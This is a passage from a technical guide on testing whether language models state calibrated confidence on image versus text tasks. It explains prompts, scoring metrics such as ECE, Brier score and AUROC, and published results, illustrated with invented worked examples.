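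Presenting the answer as the user's also improved calibration, but the experiment's design exaggerates the benefit. The models rated all four options for each question, and three of the options were always wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The result doesn't establish that the lower ratings were more useful for identifying errors.

Still, the effect could make confidence look more uniform than it is. Suppose a model would state 85% confidence for text and 70% for images when answers are pasted into a new conversation, and 15 points more for its own answers. If it can't go above 98%, its figures for its own answers become 98% and 85%, and the difference shrinks from 15 points to 13. With a boost of 25 points, the figures would be 98% and 95%, a difference of only 3 points.

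Asking for confidence in the same reply as the answer is the better main measurement because it produces the figure most users would see. Asking in a new conversation is a useful check, but it requires a second request for each question, and the tester must attach any image again. Without the image, the model can judge only whether the answer sounds plausible.

### Permission to answer "I don't know"

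Ideally, a model that may decline to answer will decline the questions it would get wrong. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested this on difficult text tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to answer everything, it got 28.2% right. When it could decline, it was right on 32.2% of the questions it answered, and on 39.4% when it first had to rate how much effort the task would take. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy barely changed, from 52.4% to 52.5%, because it seldom declined the questions it would have got wrong.

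Letting a model decline to answer is useful in practice, but it complicates a comparison between text and images. Suppose a model answers 100 image questions at 90% confidence and gets 50 right. If it may decline, it skips 40, of which 35 would have been wrong. It now gets 45 of the remaining 60 right, and its overconfidence falls from 40 points to 15, even though it still states 90% for every answer. If it never declines a text question, its overconfidence on text is measured over all the questions, but its overconfidence on images is measured over only the 60 it answered.

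The main run should therefore require the model to answer every question and express any doubt only in its stated confidence. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) does this by telling models to pick the more likely answer even when unsure. A second run can allow "I don't know", and the tester should then report how often the model declined to answer on each kind of task.

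### A prompt that works for text and images

These choices lead to a prompt such as this one, for multiple-choice questions:

> Answer the question using the material provided. Choose exactly one option, even if you are unsure. Then give the probability that your answer is correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100, where 0 means it is certainly wrong and 100 means it is certainly right.
>
> Reply in this form:
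> Answer: [letter]
> Probability correct: [number]

The phrase "the material provided" can refer to a passage, a photograph of that passage, a floor plan or a description of one. The prompt contains no mention of reading or looking, and no warning that images are difficult. The tester should also use the same reasoning setting and background instructions throughout, and keep the material and the question in the same order.

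The confidence question needs identical wording across tasks because a change in wording can itself create a difference in stated confidence. If a tester asks for a percentage on text questions and a rating from 1 to 5 on images, she can't tell whether a difference in confidence comes from the images or the scale. Different wording can also hide a real difference. A model that is less confident about images might appear equally confident because the image prompt elicited higher figures. Showing GPT-5.2 an answer as its own had an effect of 11 to 22 points, which is large enough to hide a substantial real difference.

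Dai and Wang's results favour a 0–20 scale, but a 0–100 scale makes the figures easier to compare with accuracy and with other studies. A tester who cares most about finding errors could try both scales on a small sample of each task type.

### Asking about effort and ability

Bhattacharyya and colleagues examined whether confidence is the best quality to ask a model about. They gave twelve models 38 text tasks and had them rate each attempt from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including their effort, their ability to solve the task and their confidence in the answer. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and reversed the effort ratings, so that high effort counted as a low expectation of success. They then subtracted accuracy from the ratings, so a positive gap means the rating was too optimistic.

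| Rating minus accuracy | Confidence, standard | Confidence, hard | Ability, standard | Ability, hard | Effort, standard | Effort, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 0.108 | 0.372 | 0.004 | 0.433 | 0.015 | 0.257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.025 | 0.196 | −0.084 | 0.168 | −0.169 | −0.060 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.102 | 0.340 | 0.100 | 0.333 | 0.018 | 0.085 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.157 | 0.331 | 0.148 | 0.365 | 0.030 | 0.150 |

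All twelve models had a larger confidence gap on hard tasks than on standard ones. Of the three measures (confidence, effort and ability), effort was usually the least optimistic, although Claude appeared markedly pessimistic by that measure on standard tasks. On hard tasks, the ability measure was no better than the confidence measure for GPT-5.2 mini or DeepSeek.

These gaps aren't percentage points of overconfidence, because a rating of 8 out of 10 for effort or ability isn't an estimate of how often the model is right. Reversing the effort scale also assumes that the model probably got a task wrong if it took a lot of effort. The gap for effort might be small only because effort ratings fall nearer the middle of the scale, which keeps them close to a middling accuracy.

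That explanation is incomplete, because effort ratings also varied more than confidence ratings and were often better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model's effort rating may therefore be useful even if it doesn't describe real exertion. The study included no images, so a tester who wants to use effort ratings for visual tasks has to check whether they work there. She should ask for the effort rating after the confidence figure, so that it can't influence that figure.

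### Token probabilities

A tester can also measure a model's internal confidence, such as the probability it assigned to the letter it chose in a multiple-choice question. For other questions, the tester can show the model its answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read the probability the model assigns to the word "true".

This method takes little extra computing, but it requires a model the researcher can run herself or a provider that reveals the probabilities. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite Claude as a series that doesn't offer this access. She should check the provider's current documentation before planning a study that depends on it.

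The probability of a whole sentence is harder to interpret. Multiplying the probabilities of its tokens penalises long answers, so five tokens at 90% each give 59%. The result also depends on wording. If a model gives a fact a high probability but splits it among several phrasings, each phrasing will have a low probability. Conversely, Xiong and colleagues point out that every word in a false sentence can be a likely continuation of the words before it. And if a model reasons at length before choosing "B", the probability of "B" may mostly reflect how clearly the reasoning led to that letter, not whether the reasoning was sound.

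Token probabilities are not automatically well calibrated either. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. The average gap between the probabilities of the answer letters and accuracy was about 16 points larger for the assistants in their normal chat format. Token probabilities provide a second measurement alongside stated confidence, but they also need to be compared with accuracy.

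### Agreement among repeated answers

Repeated sampling needs no access to the model's computation. The tester sends the same question several times, with the model's randomness setting (called temperature) above zero, and counts how often it gives the same answer:

agreement = number of samples that match the original answer / number of samples

If eight out of ten sampled answers to the same question match, the agreement is 80%. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) found that agreement correlated strongly with accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems.

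The main drawback is the number of requests. Ten samples for each of 400 questions means 4,000 requests, and each request about an image has to include the image. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. If a model would give the same answer 80% of the time in the long run, ten samples will often show 70% or 90%. When the answers are sentences, a person or another model has to decide which ones mean the same thing.

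Agreement between repeated answers measures how stable an answer is, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model gives an equivalent wrong answer in all 15 additional samples. Repeating the question can't reveal such an error because its cause, such as a false belief acquired in training, affects every sample.

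With images, samples can also share an error that starts in the vision encoder, which normally produces the same vectors each time it receives the same image. If the encoder misses the difference between two bands on the biologist's gel, every sample starts from the same faulty summary, and the model might choose the wrong band ten times out of ten, with 100% agreement. High agreement may therefore be weaker evidence that an answer is right for images than for text, and the tester should check how often unanimous answers are right for each task type.

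Changing the input slightly can expose some of these errors. Xiong and colleagues also generated samples by paraphrasing the question or adding a misleading hint. With images, a tester could crop or resize the image without removing anything relevant. An answer that changes with the crop deserves less trust. But cropping an image and paraphrasing a question aren't equivalent changes, so agreement figures are hard to compare between images and text.

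### Problems to look for in the replies

Before calculating any scores, the tester should count how often each confidence value occurs for each task type. A model that writes 95 beside nearly every answer will have about the same average confidence for text and images, but this may have nothing to do with images. If it writes 95 for both easy and hard text questions, it has a default number, and the tester should describe the problem that way. With access to token probabilities, the tester may be able to get a more informative estimate by weighting each possible value by its probability. A model that gives 95 a probability of 0.6, 80 a probability of 0.3 and 60 a probability of 0.1 would usually write 95, but the weighted average is 87.

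Missing replies are easier to overlook because analysis software often drops them without warning. They show up as different numbers of usable answers for different tasks. Michael and colleagues started with 230 law-school logic questions and had 86 after cleaning their data, while their science questions fell only from 1,000 to 995. The logic questions were also much harder. If the lost questions are harder than the rest, the remaining ones make the model look more accurate than it is. Refusals can also remove whole blocks of data. ChatGPT refused to read a spreadsheet in the last week of Cash and colleagues' football study, so the analysis had to leave that week out.

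If 70 of 100 image questions produce usable replies and 42 of those are right, accuracy is 60% when the tester ignores the missing replies, but it could be anywhere from 42% to 72% depending on what the other 30 answers would have been. The tester should report that range, along with the number of refusals and of replies the software couldn't read. When tasks have matched text and image versions, the tester should also compare accuracy on only the questions that produced usable replies in both.

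Software can extract a number from a reply but misinterpret it. If the scale runs from 0 to 100, "0.9" probably means 90%, but "1" could mean 1% or complete certainty. Unusual scales make the problem worse. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 3 to 38, 9% to 21% of replies, depending on the model, fell clearly outside the range. If such replies are more common for images than for text, a rule that silently deletes or converts them will distort the comparison between the two.

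Even with clean data and identical prompts, a model may use the confidence scale differently for images. It might write 80 for an image answer and 95 for a text answer when both are equally likely to be right. Photographs of text can help reveal this. If the model is about as accurate on photographed passages as on typed ones but states much lower confidence on the photographed ones, it is reacting to the image rather than to the difficulty of the question.

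The tester can also include a few questions whose correct confidence she knows. She might describe a fair coin that was flipped and hidden under a cup and ask which side is up, then ask the same question with a picture of the cup. Neither version reveals the answer, so the model should state 50% both times. If it states 50% for the description and 80% for the picture, a stated confidence of 80% doesn't mean the same thing on her text questions as on her picture questions.

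## Scoring confidence separately for each task type

For each question, the tester now has the model's stated confidence and a record of whether its answer was right. This is all the tester needs to calculate the standard calibration scores, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Companies rarely publish these scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. Anyone who wants the scores for a current model will probably have to calculate them.

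The calculations below use one invented example. A model answers 100 text questions and 100 visual-spatial questions. In each set, it states a confidence of 0.95 (95%) on 80 answers and 0.85 on the other 20.

| Invented example | Right at 0.95 | Right at 0.85 | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 77 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 94 of 100 |
| Visual-spatial | 46 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 54 of 100 |

### Overconfidence

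overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

Mean confidence is (80 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.85) / 100 = 0.93 in both sets. Overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, is 0.93 − 0.94 = −0.01 on text and 0.93 − 0.54 = 0.39 on visual-spatial questions. The model's confidence is close to its accuracy on text but 39 percentage points too high on visual-spatial questions.

This score is the easiest to explain, and its sign shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Both averages have to come from the same answers, though. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) calculates accuracy over every response but confidence scores only over responses with a valid confidence figure. Each number is fine by itself, but subtracting one from the other would compare different sets of questions.

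Errors in opposite directions cancel out when overconfidence is calculated. Suppose a model states a confidence of 1.0 on half its answers and 0.6 on the other half, and gets 80% right in each half. Its mean confidence and its accuracy are both 0.80, so its overconfidence is zero, although its stated confidence was off by 20 percentage points in each half.

### Expected calibration error and the reliability diagram

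Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents that cancelling by comparing confidence with accuracy in small groups. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0. In each bin she takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy and ignores its sign. She then averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

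For the text set, this gives 0.8 × |0.9625 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0.85 − 0.85| = 0.01. For the visual-spatial set, it gives 0.8 × |0.575 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0.40 − 0.85| = 0.39.

A reliability diagram plots the same bins as points, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the example, the text points are at (0.95, 0.96) and (0.85, 0.85), on or very near the diagonal. The visual-spatial points are at (0.95, 0.58) and (0.85, 0.40), far below it.

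The visual-spatial points also rise from left to right, so the model was right more often when it stated 0.95 than when it stated 0.85. Both confidence figures were still much too high.

A diagram can also hide how weak the evidence is, because a point based on 20 answers looks the same as one based on 2,000. The text point at 0.85 lies exactly on the diagonal, but 17 right out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 64% to 95%. A good diagram shows the number of answers in each bin and an error bar on each point.

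ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so Michael and colleagues reported overconfidence beside it. ECE also doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ECE can be zero even when confidence is uninformative. The earlier model that stated 75% every time is an example.

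### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A right answer at 0.95 confidence scores 0.05² = 0.0025, and a wrong one scores 0.95² = 0.9025. In the example, the model averages 0.05 on text questions and 0.40 on visual-spatial questions. Stating 0.5 for every answer would give no information about which answers are right, yet it would score 0.25, better than the model's stated confidence on the visual-spatial questions.

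The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability that it is right. It also rewards discrimination, which ECE doesn't, so the two can rank the same signals in opposite orders. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three confidence signals on 842 questions, of which models got 28% right. Stated confidence, after recalibration, had the lowest ECE (0.033) but the worst Brier score (0.171), while agreement among repeated answers had the highest ECE (0.068) but the best Brier score (0.147). Stated confidence stayed close to the overall accuracy, so it was calibrated but did little to identify the right answers.

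*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) explains that the Brier score penalises poor calibration and poor discrimination together. A bad score therefore doesn't show which one caused it. The score also depends on accuracy, which matters when comparing an easy task with a hard one. A model that stated 0.94 confidence for every text answer in the example would score 0.056, almost the same as the 0.0545 the model actually got. The model's text score looks excellent almost entirely because 94% of its answers were right.

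Splitting the Brier score into three parts solves this. When all answers in a bin have the same stated confidence, as they do here, the split is exact:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared gap between each bin's accuracy and overall accuracy, and a high value is good. The last part depends only on how hard the questions were for the model.

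| Invented example | Reliability | Resolution | Accuracy × (1 − accuracy) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.0001 | 0.0020 | 0.0564 | 0.0545 |
| Visual-spatial | 0.1530 | 0.0049 | 0.2484 | 0.3965 |

The visual-spatial score is 0.34 worse than the text score. About 0.19 of that comes from lower accuracy and 0.15 from poor calibration.

### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination alone. It compares every right answer with every wrong one and asks how often the right answer had the higher confidence:

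AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

The text set has 94 right answers and 6 wrong ones, which makes 564 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer had higher confidence in 231 pairs, and the two were tied in 282. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (231 + 141) / 564 = 0.66. The visual-spatial set has 54 × 46 = 2,484 pairs, with the right answer higher in 552 and 1,660 ties, so its AUROC is 0.56. Both scores are closer to 0.5 (no discrimination) than to 1 (perfect discrimination).

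Half or more of the pairs in each set are ties, because the model used only two confidence values. Some definitions, including the one in Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, give credit only when the right answer has strictly higher confidence. This hardly matters for token probabilities, which seldom tie. With stated confidence, it would lower the scores from 0.66 and 0.56 to 0.41 and 0.22, and the model would seem more confident when it was wrong. The tester should check how her software handles ties.

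AUROC doesn't measure the level of confidence. If the model had stated 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.95 and 0.85, neither AUROC would change, although its calibration would be very poor on text and quite good on visual-spatial questions. AUROC can't show overconfidence, so a tester who reports only AUROC leaves out the main finding in this example.

### Separate scores and pooled scores

The simplest way to score the model is to put all 200 answers together. Here is what that does:

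| Invented example | Text | Visual-spatial | All 200 pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Overconfidence | −0.01 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| ECE | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Brier score | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The pooled ECE of 0.19 does not match the calibration error of either set. A user who subtracted 19 points from every stated confidence would trust the text answers too little and would still overestimate the accuracy of the visual-spatial answers by 20 points.

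*Safety-Flag* (2026) found a similar real case in tests of models that classify text as harmful or harmless. Llama-3.1-8B had a pooled ECE of 0.368, but it was almost perfectly calibrated on harmful items (0.030) and very poorly calibrated on harmless ones (0.730).

Pooling tasks can also hide calibration error, because overconfidence on one task offsets underconfidence on another within the same bin. If the same bins are used throughout, the pooled ECE is at most the weighted average of the separate ECEs. The earlier model stated 75% confidence in all 200 answers, but was 95% accurate on text and 55% accurate on pictures. Its ECE is 0.20 on each set and zero when the sets are pooled.

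In *Chinese Decision* (2026), one small model had a pooled ECE of 0.28%, lower than its ECE in any single subject area, though those were also small, at 1.1% to 4.0%. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.073 on 1,065 pooled questions and an average of 0.143 across groups of questions sorted by number of answer options. Part of that increase comes from weighting the groups equally, since one group held 681 of the questions. But the model was also underconfident by 5 points in that group and overconfident by 22 points on questions with eleven or more options.

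Pooled scores can even mislead someone choosing between models. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) scored models on IsoBench's matched text and image problems. On all the image problems together, OpenAI's o3 had an ECE of 0.037 and the smaller o4-mini had 0.110, so o3 looks about three times better. But o3 did worse than o4-mini on mathematics (0.088 against 0.054) and science (0.094 against 0.022). It did better than o4-mini on games, with an ECE of 0.162, and on algorithms, with 0.034. o3's overall ECE is lower than three of its four subject figures, almost certainly because errors in opposite directions cancelled.

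Pooling task types can also inflate AUROC. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.95 for every text answer and 0.55 for every visual-spatial one, and these figures match its accuracy on each set. Its AUROC within each set is 0.50, because every answer has the same confidence, but its pooled AUROC is 0.77. The model's confidence indicates which task type is harder for it, which is useful, but not which of its visual-spatial answers are wrong.

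Scoring each task type separately makes each set smaller, which pushes ECE upwards. *Safety-Flag* keeps pooled ECE as its main measure for that reason. For a comparison between text and visual-spatial tasks, it is better to collect more questions of each kind, because pooling removes the difference the tester wants to measure.

Each of the two task types may itself contain different kinds of questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for groups of similar questions on which a model was over- or underconfident, without defining the groups beforehand. Across twelve models and four benchmarks, some combinations of model and benchmark showed much the same error on all questions, while others had some groups with pronounced overconfidence and some with pronounced underconfidence. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification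 for LLM Agents*, found that averaging over all the stages of a long task hid overconfidence that appeared only in the late stages. A tester with enough visual-spatial questions should at least score those about images with readable text separately.

### A direct test of uniformity

The separate scores show that the model is well calibrated on one task type and badly calibrated on the other. They don't directly measure the claim that its confidence is uniform. For that, the tester can divide the difference in confidence between the two task types by the difference in accuracy:

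confidence-to-accuracy ratio = (mean confidence on text − mean confidence on visual-spatial) / (accuracy on text − accuracy on visual-spatial)

In the example, this is (0.93 − 0.93) / (0.94 − 0.54) = 0 / 0.40 = 0. A ratio of zero means that average confidence is the same on both tasks, and a ratio of one means that it differs by as much as accuracy does. If the model's average confidence on the visual-spatial questions had been 0.83, the ratio would be 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, so its confidence would have fallen a quarter as much as its accuracy. A negative ratio means that the model is more confident on the task it does worse on, and a ratio above one means that its confidence differs between the tasks by more than its accuracy does.

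This ratio is not a standard index, so anyone who reports it should give the formula and all four averages. Michael and colleagues' hard-easy coefficient, a related measure, is the slope of overconfidence against difficulty.

The ratio makes some earlier results easier to compare. It is about 0.08 for Gemini 1.5 Flash on sketches and trivia using the estimates the model gave after the tasks, and about 0.4 using its predictions before them. For Michael and colleagues' age-at-death questions, it is 0.56 between the narrowest and widest margins. Only Gemini's later estimates came close to uniform confidence.

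A model can have a ratio of one and still be poorly calibrated. For example, if its mean confidence is 0.95 on a task where its accuracy is 0.70, and 0.65 on a task where its accuracy is 0.40, the ratio is one but the model is overconfident by 25 percentage points on both tasks. The ratio also doesn't explain why accuracy differs. With matched tasks, the tester can calculate it separately for the change from text to image and the change from non-spatial to spatial content.

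The ratio of the confidence difference to the accuracy difference becomes unreliable when the two accuracies are close. If accuracy is 90% on text and 86% on images, and confidence differs by 2 points, the ratio is 0.5. But with 100 questions of each type, the accuracy difference is 4 points, give or take 9 points, so the true ratio could be almost anything. The tester should calculate the ratio only when the interval for the accuracy difference clearly excludes zero.

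### How much of the difference could be chance

For two separate sets of questions, the usual 95% interval for a difference in accuracy is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where

standard error = √(a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + a₂(1 − a₂)/n₂)

and a₁, a₂, n₁ and n₂ are the two accuracies and the two numbers of questions. In the example, this is √(0.94 × 0.06/100 + 0.54 × 0.46/100) = 0.055, which gives an interval of about 11 points either way. The true accuracy difference is probably between 29 and 51 points. Halving that uncertainty would take four times as many questions.

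Confidence varies much less from answer to answer than correctness does, so the tester knows the difference in mean confidence more precisely. That difference is zero, give or take about 1 point, so the ratio is within about 0.03 of zero. When the ratio isn't near zero, uncertainty in the accuracy difference matters more, and it is easier to estimate the ratio's uncertainty by resampling than with a formula. The tester draws 100 questions at random from each set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ratio. She repeats this several thousand times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of results. If the questions are matched, she should draw each text version together with its image version.

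Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that these usual intervals are too narrow for small test sets. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals for accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. For a score of 100 out of 100, it gives a standard error of zero, which would mean the model could never make a mistake. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which gives 96% to 100% in that case and can be calculated with statistical software. In the example, combining the Wilson intervals of the two sets gives an accuracy difference of 29 to 50 points, so the choice of interval makes little difference here.

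All of this assumes the questions are independent. If 100 visual-spatial questions come from 20 images with five questions each, misreading one image could cause five errors. The interval should then be wider, and the tester should resample whole images instead of single questions.

### Why a small sample raises ECE

The measured accuracy in a bin will usually be a little above or below its true value by chance, and because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, these differences add up. Binned ECE therefore comes out above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, as *V-ECE* (2026) notes. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 answers each time. With 15 bins, ECE was consistently and substantially above zero.

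In the invented example, even if the model's text confidence were perfectly calibrated, so that answers given with 95% and 85% confidence were right exactly that often in the long run, a sample of 100 answers would still give an ECE of about 0.03 on average. The measured ECE of 0.01 is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, and it is low partly by chance. If the model spread its 100 answers evenly over ten confidence values between 0.5 and 1, each bin would hold only ten answers, and chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.1.

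Chance also affects hard tasks more than easy ones, because the number of right answers varies most when accuracy is near 50%. A model that was perfectly calibrated on both sets, stating about 0.56 and 0.46 on the visual-spatial questions, would average an ECE of about 0.05 there and 0.03 on text. A tester could mistake that difference for worse calibration on images. The measured ECE of 0.39 is far too large to be chance, but 0.06 against 0.03 would not show a difference in calibration at this sample size.

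### How the choice of bins changes ECE

The tester has to choose the number of bins and their boundaries. The choice hardly matters in the example. Putting all of each set's answers in one bin would still give 0.01 and 0.39, because the gaps between confidence and accuracy within each set all have the same sign.

In other cases, the bin edges matter a lot, especially since models tend to state round numbers. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* puts a confidence of exactly 0.90 in the bin below 0.9, while Michael and colleagues put it in the bin above and gave 1.0 its own bin. Suppose a model states 0.90 on 50 answers and gets 40 right, then states 0.95 on another 50 and gets them all right. Under the first rule, the two values fall in different bins and ECE is 0.075. Under the second, they share a bin, their calibration errors partly cancel and ECE is 0.025.

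The number of bins can change a comparison too. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, stated confidence and a signal read from inside the model had nearly the same ECE with 10 bins (0.033 and 0.034). With 15 bins, the ECE values for the same answers were 0.037 and 0.050.

These effects shrink with larger samples. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities, using at least 734 questions per model and dataset. Switching between several methods of estimating calibration error changed the difference between the two signals by only 0.005 to 0.027 on average. The difference changed by 0.287 when they measured the answer's token probabilities with different text before the answer.

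Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of answers give a more accurate ECE than bins of equal width, and that the best number of bins grows with the sample. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive mathematical limits on the error for both kinds of bin. But equal numbers are often impossible with stated confidence. If a model writes 0.95 beside 80 of 100 answers, those 80 can only be split between bins arbitrarily. It is simpler to give each common value its own bin and merge the rare ones with their neighbours. Whichever bins the tester chooses, she should fix them before seeing the results and use the same ones for both task types.

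### When accuracy is near 100%

AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so it needs a reasonable number of both. The text set in the example has only six wrong answers, three at each confidence level. Changing the model's stated confidence on one of them from 0.85 to 0.95 would lower AUROC from 0.66 to 0.58, and changing one from 0.95 to 0.85 would raise it to 0.74. A similar change to one of the 46 visual-spatial errors would move the visual-spatial AUROC by about 0.01.

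A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of 0.44 to 0.88 for text questions and 0.48 to 0.64 for visual-spatial questions. The higher value for text, 0.66 against 0.56, is therefore not evidence that the model's confidence distinguishes correct from incorrect answers better on text.

This problem affects much larger studies. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) gave 33 models 1,500 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, with 250 questions from each of six subject groups. Cacioli asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer and calculated AUROC for every model in every group.

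Averaged across the models, AUROC was highest on applied professional subjects such as law and medicine (0.750) and lowest on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). When Cacioli resampled the questions 500 times, the applied subjects ranked first every time, and formal reasoning and natural science each ranked in the bottom two more than 90% of the time.

Cacioli tested individual models' profiles by splitting the questions into random halves and checking whether each model's strong and weak subjects were the same in both. The typical correlation was only 0.16, so most of each profile was noise. Overall AUROC was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.87 between halves across the models.

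The profiles were unreliable because capable models made so few errors. The 198 combinations of model and subject group had a median of 20 errors, and 28 of them had fewer than 10. GLM-5, which completed only part of the test, appeared to discriminate best on the humanities, but its AUROC of 0.818 there was based on three errors. A few differences were clear despite the small number of errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science, and the intervals were far apart. But this was the widest gap among the 33 models, and the most extreme of many noisy results usually overstates the true difference.

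Cacioli's questions were all text, but comparing a single model's results on text and images gives the same kind of profile, with two groups instead of six. The tester should therefore choose the number of questions in each group based on how many wrong answers she needs. To collect 50 wrong answers, she would need about 830 text questions if the model is 94% accurate on text, and about 110 visual-spatial questions if it is 54% accurate on those. If she can't get that many, she can still measure overconfidence and the confidence-to-accuracy ratio, which use averages over all the answers.

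High accuracy can also change what a rise in AUROC means. AUROC rose from 0.565 for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. Cacioli found that the newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. On the rest, its confidence was on average only 2.7 points lower than the older model's. AUROC rose mainly because the newer model corrected most of these confident errors. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798, and confidence on the remaining errors fell more, by 7.9 points.

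A tester with matched tasks can use this method by taking the questions that the model got right as text but wrong as an image, and comparing its stated confidence on the two versions. If its stated confidence is 0.94 for text and 0.93 for images, it barely changed in response to the switch that made the model fail.

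## What studies that measured both accuracy and confidence found

The strongest studies test a model on the same problems as text and as images, and record its accuracy and stated confidence on both. Xuan and colleagues did this in 2025 with the IsoBench problems. Most of the models they tested seem to have been almost as confident with images as with text, although they were much less accurate with images. The two most accurate models, o3 and GPT-5, were exceptions. Other studies compare unrelated tasks or use only one format, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of images, but some cover newer models.

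### The same problems as text and as images

IsoBench covers four subjects. In mathematics, the model gets a function as a formula or a plot and has to decide, for example, whether the curve is convex or concave. In algorithms, it gets a network of points as a drawing or a grid of numbers showing which points are linked. In games, it gets a chess position as a picture of the board or the list of moves that led to it. The science questions come with a diagram or a written description of it.

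Xuan and colleagues asked 15 models to reason step by step, answer, and state a confidence from 0% to 100%. These are the results for seven of them, with all four subjects pooled:

| Model | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, image | ECE, text | ECE, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 78.2% | 53.7% | 0.200 | 0.431 |
| InternVL3 78B | 76.8% | 54.1% | 0.198 | 0.412 |
| GPT-4o | 80.7% | 64.2% | 0.178 | 0.332 |
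| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 75.2% | 0.131 | 0.216 |
| o4-mini | 88.8% | 78.1% | 0.058 | 0.110 |
| o3 | 89.7% | 79.5% | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| GPT-5 | 90.4% | 82.6% | 0.049 | 0.050 |

ECE was clearly higher for images in 12 of the 15 models. It was about the same for both formats in GPT-5, and lower for images in o3 and Qwen2-VL 7B, a small older model. Qwen2-VL 7B was also the only model that got more image problems right than text problems (49% against 44%), so its ECE was also higher in the format where it was less accurate.

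The calibration gap between text and images doesn't depend much on the prompt. When Xuan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for three guesses with a probability for each, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.106 on text and 0.199 on images.

### How far confidence fell

A higher ECE on images doesn't establish that confidence is uniform. A model whose confidence fell half as much as its accuracy would also have a higher ECE on images. Mean confidence would settle the matter, but Xuan and colleagues don't report it for these problems. Accuracy and ECE do set limits on it, though:

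accuracy − ECE ≤ mean confidence ≤ accuracy + ECE

Because gaps can't cancel in ECE, it can't be smaller than the overall difference between mean confidence and accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every bin, nothing would have cancelled anyway, and mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. That is probably close to the truth for the four models with the largest errors, since Xuan and colleagues describe systematic overconfidence across a wide range of confidence levels on another of their benchmarks. On that assumption, the figures are:

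| Model | Estimated mean confidence, text | Estimated mean confidence, image | Fall in confidence (points) | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 98.2% | 96.8% | 1.4 | 24.5 |
| InternVL3 78B | 96.6% | 95.3% | 1.3 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 97.4% | 1.1 | 16.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.0% | 96.8% | 2.2 | 10.7 |

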